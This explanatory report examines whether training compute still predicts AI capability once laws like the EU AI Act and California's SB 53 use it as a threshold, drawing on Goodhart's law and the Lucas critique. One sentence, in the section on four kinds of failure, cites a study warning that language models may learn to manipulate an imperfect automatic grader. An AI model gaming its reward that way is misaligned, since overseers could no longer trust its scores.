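# Scaling laws under pressure: does training compute still predict AI capability once laws and companies target it?

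## How is computing power linked to AI capability, and who relies on the link?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months, compared with about every two years before that. Models became far more capable over the same period, and researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute.

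The European Union and three American states now use training compute to decide which models come under safety duties. AI companies use it to plan their next models, and the investors who pay for the data centres expect more compute to produce more capable models. They are all using training compute, which is fairly easy to count, as a proxy, or stand-in, for what a model can do, which is hard to measure.

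### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. AI training consists mostly of these operations. Some arithmetic uses whole numbers, which is why the American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations". The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

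FLOP, a count of operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Even specialists mix up the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second while discussing limits on totals. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set one limit on the total operations used to train a model and another on the speed of a computing cluster.

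Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 10,000 chips running for a little over five weeks. This assumes the chips run at full speed throughout, which real training runs do not achieve. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates use a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and leave out salaries and every experiment before the final run.

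### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, after each batch of guesses. Researchers usually measure its error by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and rises as the probability falls. Researchers average it over a large body of text.

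When they train a series of models with more and more compute, the average loss falls along a smooth curve. The simplest form is a power law:

L(C) = A × C^(−b)

Here L is the average loss, C is the training compute, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. In a power law, multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor, whatever the starting amount. The exponent b is small. If b is 0.05, a round figure close to the first published fits for language models in 2020, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 2.00 would fall by 11 percent to 1.78, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would rise from 13.5 to 16.8 percent.

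With the same exponent, halving the loss would take roughly a million (2^20) times as much compute. Many versions of the formula also add a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and then only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks. With a floor of 1.00, the same tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 2.00 to only 1.89.

Developers still pay for more compute because small falls in average loss have tended to come with large gains in what models can do. But the scaling formula predicts only average loss, not whether the next model will be able to find a flaw in a piece of software or plan a chemical synthesis. Heim and Koessler list several ways in which ability improves unevenly as loss falls. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, larger models did better again with further scale. On other tasks, ability seemed to jump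 suddenly.

Some of those jumps appear because people often score only whether the final answer is exactly right. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves the problem about 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it solves 36 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 82 percent. Gradual progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump when only final answers are scored.

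The constants A and b apply only to a particular recipe, meaning a given model design, training method and mixture of data. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. Recipes improve year after year, with or without regulation, so a fixed amount of compute produces more capability over time. This fall in the compute needed for a given capability is efficiency drift.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

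Lawmakers want to know how much harm a model could do. Training compute is loosely linked to loss, loss to capability, and capability to harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and on how well society copes with attacks and failures. They argue for using it anyway on practical grounds.

Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it as a single number from the model's specifications or infer it from records of hardware use. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so companies work out the total before they start. This lets a regulator impose duties on the training itself, such as security against theft, instead of waiting for the finished model. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long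 without seeing the developer's data or design. Direct tests of capability are a better guide to danger, but they require access to a finished model and go out of date.

California has written these considerations into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025) tells the Department of Technology what to consider each year in revising the compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outside parties can verify it.

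Training with more compute also costs more, so a high compute threshold exempts universities and small firms. This advantage shrinks over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so a growing number of organisations can afford to cross any fixed threshold.

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful guide to risk and that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He warned, in a passage CSIS reproduces, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

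Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Crossing the line should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then decide which safeguards a developer needs. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a rough measure in this way, placing extra duties and closer scrutiny on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union. This seems to be a good answer to the worry that a compute line catches harmless models, since a false alarm leads to some paperwork and some tests. It is a much weaker answer to Newsom, because a dangerous model below the line never gets the closer scrutiny.

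Heim and Koessler's most important claim is that compute is hard to circumvent. A company can tune a model to score lower or higher on a particular test without changing much else about it, but they argue that a developer who trains with less compute gets a less capable model. They specify that this holds for a given model design and training algorithm. They treat improving efficiency as natural progress, which it mostly is, and expect any weakening of the link to be slow. But a law that burdens developers for using more compute gives them a reason to look for another design, another algorithm, or somewhere else to do the computation. Such strategic responses, which can also include changes in reporting or spending, need not be slow.

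### The legal lines and what happens above them

Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but American states have been copying the 10^26 figure since. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. On the illustrative curve above, a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about 11 percent. If the compute used to train frontier models grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold in about twenty months.

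| Rule | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption of systemic risk) | In force | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | While in force: tell the government about training plans; report on the security of the model's parameters; share the results of adversarial testing |
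| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework; summarise catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but 72 hours for incident reports. Large developers: register with the state |
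| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Much as in New York. Large developers: hire an independent auditor every year |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm to society, unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission's AI Office may also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS notes a lower EU threshold of 10^23 operations, above which providers must have technical documentation and a copyright policy.

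The three state laws are very similar, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In California and New York, anyone who has started training and intends to use that much compute already counts as a frontier developer, according to the statute that AGORA reproduces and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

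New York's RAISE Act originally used compute to decide which companies counted as large, but amendments replaced compute with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

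Companies' incentive to stay under the compute threshold probably comes more from the duties than from the fines. The fines look small next to a training run that costs $70 million or more. California's clause on civil penalties (up to $1 million per violation) names only large frontier developers, so the fines hardly reach small companies. A large developer must publish its safety framework, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only inside the company. From 2028 Illinois also requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such mandate in the United States. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and the developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions. A company might well accept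 delay or awkward engineering to avoid these requirements. In Europe, where the threshold is lower, the AI Office can also designate smaller models, which reduces the benefit of stopping just short of it.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers about six times as many tracked models as the American threshold of 10^26. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are outside estimates, and they include only models that Epoch has enough information to place.

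Any of the state thresholds could be overturned. The Trump administration created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a national law that would override them. Its June 2026 order on frontier models set up only a voluntary review, so no federal rule has replaced Executive Order 14110.

### Companies and investors

Companies relied on scaling laws before legislators did. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses, and extends it to the size it can afford to forecast the big model's loss before committing the money. Without a forecast, it would be hard to justify a single run that occupies tens of thousands of chips. Heim and Koessler attribute the rapid growth in training compute largely to investment in bigger models, which had shown better capabilities. The relation therefore reinforces itself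 to some degree, because people who believe that compute brings capability buy more of it, and the new models add points to the same curve.

Some companies also recommended compute to governments as a basis for thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues cite two examples. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft called a compute threshold perhaps the best option available at the time. Chinese scholars have included compute among the criteria in a draft AI law. American export controls on chips also rely on the link between compute and capability, since a country that cannot buy fast chips will struggle to accumulate training compute.

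The evidence for scaling laws comes mostly from developers who wanted the best model their budget would allow and had no reason to care how their compute total looked to others. Companies near 10^25 or 10^26 operations now have a reason to care, because the total determines which duties they owe. A company that wants to avoid those duties will look for ways to gain capability that don't add to the count, which could weaken the link between compute and capability.

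## Why might a regularity fail once people act on it?

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Around 1970, researchers at the Bank of England fitted equations that related the money people and firms held to incomes, prices and interest rates. If the equations kept working, a central bank could aim for a certain growth in money and expect a certain path for spending. In March 1972 one of the Bank's researchers, L. D. D. Price, concluded that the equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy.

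They were already failing by then. Graham Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* fitted an equation to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used it to predict M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, for the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of them. In eight, the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error, which is roughly its typical miss over the years used to fit it. A similar equation for M1, a narrower measure, missed by that much in only two quarters.

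### Goodhart's law

In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He later called this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks had tended to target whichever measure of money had the steadiest relation to incomes, and it seemed to him that the relation then broke down worst for the measure they had picked.

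The British case fits this explanation only in part, because a change in the rules seems to have broken the relation before M3 became a formal target. Hacche blames the failure of the M3 equation mainly on a reform of September 1971, which ended the big banks' agreements on interest rates and lifted the ceilings on their lending. Banks began to compete for large deposits, which became more attractive to hold. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, it explained the growth of M3 better. Argy, Brennan and Stevens date the adoption of monetary targets to around 1975, after the equation had failed.

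The relation may also have been less solid than it seemed. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, calls the relation's earlier stability partly a historical accident, because economists had looked for definitions of money that fitted the past.

Many people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is about a measure, whereas Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities. The difference matters for training compute because a regulator could count every operation in a training run correctly, so that the total was still a good measure of compute, and yet find that it no longer predicted capability. Goodhart's wording covers that case directly. He also wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse, so some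 may survive. And he noticed that officials who have set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim a success.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas explained why economists should expect such breakdowns. The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policies in force. When the policy changes, people decide differently, and the numbers in the equations change too.

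One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The big forecasting models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas used a simple model to show how this trade-off could appear in the data even if governments could not exploit it.

He imagines many separate markets. A supplier sees the price of her own good rise. If customers want more of that good she should produce more, but if all prices are rising she has no reason to. She cannot tell which it is, so she guesses from experience. Output then follows

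output above trend = θ × β × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β is how strongly suppliers respond to a price rise they think is specific to their own good, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise they attribute to their own market.

Suppose that β is 1, θ is one half and everybody expects 2 percent inflation (these numbers are invented). In a year of 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above trend. An economist looking back over many years with the same expectations would see half a point of extra output for each extra point of inflation. But if the government then aims for 4 percent every year, people come to expect 4 percent, the bracket shrinks to zero and output returns to trend.

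Bigger surprises don't work for long either. θ depends on how much the general price level varies relative to the prices of individual goods. If the two vary equally, θ is one half. If the variance of the general price level becomes nine times as large, θ falls to one tenth, because suppliers have learned that most price rises reflect general inflation rather than a higher relative price for their own goods. The parameters of the curve therefore depend on the policy regime under which economists estimated them.

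Lucas thought that an equation's parameters could also shift for reasons other than policy, and in a footnote he gives technological change as an example. For compute, that would be efficiency drift. He also thought that existing models would keep forecasting well over short periods, since people mostly adapt slowly. A company might therefore still predict its next model accurately from its own scaling curve, while a legislator using the same curve misjudged the effects of a new threshold.

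But he warned that some policies cause an immediate jump. This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's expectation that the link between compute and capability will weaken only slowly, because slow change in years without a rule is weak evidence about what would happen once a rule was introduced.

The critique does not always predict a weaker relation. In another of Lucas's examples, standard estimates of how a tax credit affects investment assumed that companies thought the credit was permanent. Lucas calculated that if they expected it to come and go, its effect could be about seven times as large in an extreme case, because they would hurry to invest while it lasted. American compute thresholds may also prove temporary. A developer who expected a court to strike one down might delay a large run for some months without changing how it trains models.

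### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that people often conflate under Goodhart's name. In each, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a metric. For a compute threshold, the metric is training compute and the goal is roughly to identify the most capable models.

Regressional Goodhart happens because the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the cases with the highest metric also means choosing cases with high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. For training compute, the noise is mostly the quality of the recipe. Some runs pass 10^25 operations because the company is building a very capable model, and others because the recipe wastes operations. Models above that threshold will therefore be less capable, on average,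 than someone who treated compute as an exact measure would expect. The loose link between capability and harm adds more noise.

The harm from targeting a metric depends on the noise in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the case where the metric equals the goal plus noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the metric remains useful. If enormous values are more common in the noise than in the goal, a higher metric can go with a lower goal among the top cases. For training runs, this would take a handful of gigantic runs that went badly wrong. Ordinary differences between training recipes probably wouldn't be enough.

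In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the metric outside the range where anyone had checked the relation. One version occurs when the formula is too simple. For example, a scaling curve with a floor and one without can look much alike over a few small runs but give quite different predictions for a run a thousand times larger.

The other version is a change of regime, where a new process produces the data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs because scale was the main driver of capability for several years. OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, came from a different method. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says o1-preview and o1-mini would probably have fallen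 outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. This case differs slightly from the one Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because the regime changed when a new method arrived, not at a particular amount of compute.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a metric or its causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters the marks in the register, which doesn't change what the pupils have learned. Compute and capability share a cause, because companies with a lot of money buy many chips and also hire the best researchers. A government that gave chips to a weak laboratory would get less capability than the scaling curve suggested, since the researchers wouldn't come with the chips. A strong laboratory made to use fewer chips would lose less capability than the curve suggested, since it would keep its researchers.

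Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with aims of their own. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In the formal version, the person facing the incentive finds a cause that hardly varied when the regulator studied the relation, and starts to vary it. For compute, one such cause might be the share of a model's computation that takes place outside its counted training run. Developers used to have no legal reason to care about that share.

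*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies these four categories to a different kind of scaling law, whose fitted curves describe what happens when a language model learns to score well with an imperfect automatic grader. The models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the grader on purpose, and the paper warns that the curves may break down once models can.

### A small model

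Some invented numbers show how a compute threshold could change the relation that an outsider sees. Suppose that

capability = a + b × log(compute) + effort

Suppose capability is a score on some broad test, and effort is algorithmic work, such as designing a better training recipe, which developers concentrate on their largest runs. A run of 10^23 operations with no special effort scores 20. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the extra effort developers put into each tenfold larger run adds another 5.

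| Run (operations) | Base | From compute | From effort | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10^24 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 10^25 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 10^26 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 65 |
| Planned at 10^26, held just under 10^25 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 55 |

An outsider who can see compute and scores, but not effort, would fit a line to the first four rows and conclude that ten times the compute adds 15 points. Compute adds only 10 of those points, and the other 5 come from developers' habit of putting their best people on the biggest runs. In Lucas's terms, a law can change that habit, which is a decision rule, but not the effect of compute, which is technology.

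Now suppose that a law puts heavy duties on runs above 10^25 operations. A developer who was planning a run of 10^26 cuts it to just under the threshold but keeps the same people working on it. The outsider's line predicts a score of 50, but the model scores 55. A regulator who still used that line would underestimate every model of this kind.

How the slope changes depends on where the big developers end up. Suppose another developer, with the same effort, leaves a wide margin and stops at 10^24. Its model scores 45, where the old line predicted 35. The slope between these two developers is 10, because effort no longer rises with compute. But if all the big developers crowd just under 10^25, and the outsider fits a single line through them and the smaller runs that the law never touched, the slope can rise. Fitting the table's first three rows and its last one gives a slope of about 16.4,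 steeper than before. Somebody who checked only whether the slope had fallen would wrongly conclude that compute had become a better guide, even though the compute total no longer distinguishes a model that scores 50 from one that scores 55.

Holding compute down also saves money. If the developer spends the savings on algorithmic work that adds another 10 points, the model scores 65 after all, with a tenth of the compute.

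Efficiency drift can produce the same score at the threshold. If better training recipes spread to everybody and add 5 points to every run, an ordinary model trained with 10^25 operations also scores 55. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two explanations using only models of that size, but they could by also testing models trained with 10^23 operations, because drift raises the score there from 20 to 25 and the threshold doesn't affect it.

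### What the argument needs

A developer will stay under the line only if the law's duties cost more than the capability it gives up is worth. In the example, the developer gives up 10 points of capability, which few would do to escape some paperwork. Suppose that each point is worth $20 million to the developer after paying for the compute, and that the duties cost $50 million (both figures are again invented). A developer who had planned a run of 10^26 operations would lose $200 million by staying under the line, so it crosses. A developer who had planned 1.2 × 10^25 would lose only about 0.8 points, worth $16 million, so it stays under. The break-even point is a planned run of about 1.8 × 10^25. The law would therefore leave no runs between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10^25 and a cluster just below the line, which is the pattern that a bunching test looks for.

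The real gap might be wider, because a developer who has carefully chosen the size of a training run gains little more from the last bit of compute than it costs.

The pressure a law puts on the relation between compute and capability depends on what happens when a developer crosses its threshold. Crossing a threshold that serves only as an initial filter has milder consequences, so such a threshold puts less pressure on the relation. A threshold that barred people from training or releasing a model would put a lot of pressure on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues against using compute this way.

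A developer also needs some way to keep capability up, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list several. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, meaning train it further on narrower material. It can also use an existing model to train a new one, enlarge a trained model and keep training it, or let the model do more computation when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

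Many of these methods would exist without any law, because compute is expensive. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used very little compute to merge open-source models into one that did better on benchmarks than either of its parents. The article adds that nobody yet knew how widely this method would work. A threshold makes such methods more attractive, which changes how soon developers adopt them and which developers do. The strategic response and the drift may therefore consist of the same techniques.

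The usual version of the argument also requires loose measurement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some earlier proposals for counting compute would let developers game the system, for example by leaving out discarded branches of a training run. But in the small model, the relation shifts even though the developer really does use less compute and reports it accurately. So if crossing the threshold is burdensome, either a substitute for compute or a loose count seems to be enough to shift the relation. The two also overlap, since algorithmic research, the substitute, requires experiments, and a broader definition of compute would count the operations they use.

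Most warnings of this kind about compute thresholds are about gaming or loopholes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, for example, says that thresholds could lead developers to game them instead of addressing risks. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in how lawmakers regulate them, but its point doesn't depend on that.

### When a relation survives

Some relations do not depend on anyone's decisions. A speed limit changes how fast people drive, but not how far a car travels after the driver brakes at a given speed. Similarly, the number of operations a chip can perform in a week does not depend on anyone's decisions, and the same is very nearly true of the loss that a given training recipe reaches with a given amount of compute. Heim and Koessler had this last relation in mind when they called compute hard to circumvent, and they seem to be right about it. The curve that legislators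 and investors use is looser. It is drawn across many companies and recipes, and it also reflects everything those companies chose to do alongside buying chips.

A relation that does depend on decisions can still survive if the rule is a small burden compared with the gain from more compute. In the example above, every developer planning more than 1.8 × 10^25 operations crosses the line and trains as before. If companies keep increasing their compute several-fold each year, most at the frontier will spend very little time near any fixed line. People who rely on a relation when planning can also help keep it true, as companies may do when they put their best people and data into the runs they expect to be best.

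### What each mechanism would leave in the data

| Cause | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| Efficiency drift | Capability rises at every level of compute, including far below the lines and in countries and years without a rule |
| Regressional | Wide scatter around the curve, with no change when a law arrives |
| Extremal | The curve bends beyond a certain size, or when a new method arrives, for developers everywhere |
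| Causal | When something outside a company changes its compute, capability moves by less than the fitted slope predicts |
| Adversarial, by substitution | Runs pile up just under a legal line with a gap above it, and the held-down models are unusually capable for their compute |
| Adversarial, by counting | The pile shows up in companies' reported totals but not in outside estimates based on their chips and running time |

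Regressional and extremal failures can happen even if no developer has heard of the law. Only the adversarial rows describe a strategic response by developers, and signs of that response should appear only at the legal thresholds. Many runs bunched at 3 × 10^24 operations, where no law sets a threshold, would suggest an ordinary cause, such as the size of a popular chip cluster.

Timing is a less reliable clue than place because training runs take months to plan, so developers may respond to a law once they expect it to pass. A comparison of models from before and after its starting date would then understate the law's effect. A shift in timing shows up as runs bunched shortly before a rule begins or shortly after one ends, with no change in the training recipe.

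Secrecy can hide all of these signs. A developer whose training run is near a legal threshold may stop publishing anything about its compute. The data would then be missing the models that the law affected most, and the remaining models could still lie close to the old curve.

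## What counts as training compute, and how much room does the count leave?

Compute thresholds rely on developers being able to put a single number on a training project. Developers first decide which computations to include, then estimate the total, since nobody counts the operations one by one. Two companies that did the same work could honestly arrive at quite different totals.

In July, the European Commission (2025) issued the most detailed official rules on what to count, in guidelines for providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (European Commission, *General FAQ*). California's SB 53 has only one sentence on what to count.

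### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model's design. For each token of training text, the model first computes a guess, which takes about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. It then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trains on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

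The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed, and U the utilisation, the average share of that speed the chips reach. The Commission's example is an image model that needed 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 10^23 operations.

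DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows the weak point of each method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for any given token. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the smaller parameter count and 6.0 × 10^25, six times the European threshold, with the larger one. The smaller count is the right one, since the Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A similar calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported.

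The hardware method's result depends on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic as the H100, and the Commission puts the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. The reported hours and the Commission's utilisation figure of 50 percent give 5.0 × 10^24 operations for the run, 1.5 times the formula's result. The two methods would agree if the chips had reached only 33 percent of their peak. The utilisation figure on standard monitoring software doesn't help, because it measures how much of the time a chip was busy, and a busy chip may be calculating at a third of its peak speed.

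Peak speed is ambiguous too. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Using the 8-bit peak speed and keeping the 50 percent utilization would give 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold.

The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A provider could therefore honestly report 1.0 × 10^25 when the true total is 1.3 × 10^25. Providers must make an estimate before the main pretraining run starts and track the total throughout the model's development. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how they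 estimated it.

### What belongs in the total

The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total.

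| Item | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, apart from the training of separate models that score the answers | Counts; no mention of scoring models |
| Synthetic data | Counts if the data are not public, including samples the developer threw away | No mention |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Do not count if they contributed only lessons for the staff | No mention |
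| Merged models | The training behind all the merged weights counts | No mention; perhaps a "material modification" |
| Reused or expanded weights | The earlier training counts as well | The developer's additions count; another company's earlier training is unclear |
| Safety tests and evaluations | Do not count | No mention |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and nobody disputes that it counts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at tasks, a program or another model scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The guidelines have no separate entry for writing the attempts, but their general rule seems to cover it. A developer who applied the six-operations formula to the attempts would leave out the writing, which takes about two more operations per parameter for each token.

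Synthetic data are training examples that a model produces. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. It excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, reasoning that a provider may be unable to tell them from other public text. For the lower European threshold of 10^23 operations, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts, so generating synthetic data does not.

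The rule on failed runs is harder to apply. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a stage in which the developers trained several versions with different learning rates to find the best one. The discarded versions contributed only information, so they look like exploratory runs, which do not count. But the developers needed all of them to find the best version, and the Commission counts discarded synthetic data for that reason. The guidelines do not settle whether the discarded versions count. An easier case comes from the same project, where the developers trained two copies of the model in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each, and merged them, so both runs count.

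There are good reasons to leave failed experiments out. Scaling laws describe single runs, so adding the experiments would make the total fit the curve less well. A provider cannot know before training starts how many experiments will fail, and one experiment may help ten later models. But a company that moves some of its compute from the final run to experiments lowers its official total, and may still find a training recipe that offsets the lost compute.

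### One project, four totals

A hypothetical project uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^24 for generating synthetic data, and 4 × 10^24 for failed runs.

| Part | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Failed runs | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

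If the developer counts only the parts that SB 53 names, the total is 9 × 10^24, which is just below the European threshold and far below the Californian one. The Commission's rules also count the synthetic data, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Including the failed runs would raise it to 1.5 × 10^25.

The model is the same in every row, but small facts about its data determine which side of the European threshold it falls on. If the developer published the synthetic data, the Commission's total would drop back to 9 × 10^24. If the developer had kept one sample in ten and wrongly counted only the kept samples, it would report 9.2 × 10^24.

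Even a developer who counts the right items may report a figure on either side of the threshold. A true total of 1.1 × 10^25 is within 30 percent of a reported figure as low as about 8.5 × 10^24. The developer may not choose the low end at will, because the figure has to be its best judgement, but an engineer who assumed somewhat low utilisation could reach it in good faith.

### When another company modifies the model

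The Commission counts all further training by a model's original developer as part of the same model, so the total can keep growing after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

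The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification, on the same amount of data, takes more compute on a larger model. It expects a modification that reaches the limit to change the model's behaviour significantly, but acknowledges that few may do so at present. A company whose modification reaches the limit has to document only its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for models in that class.

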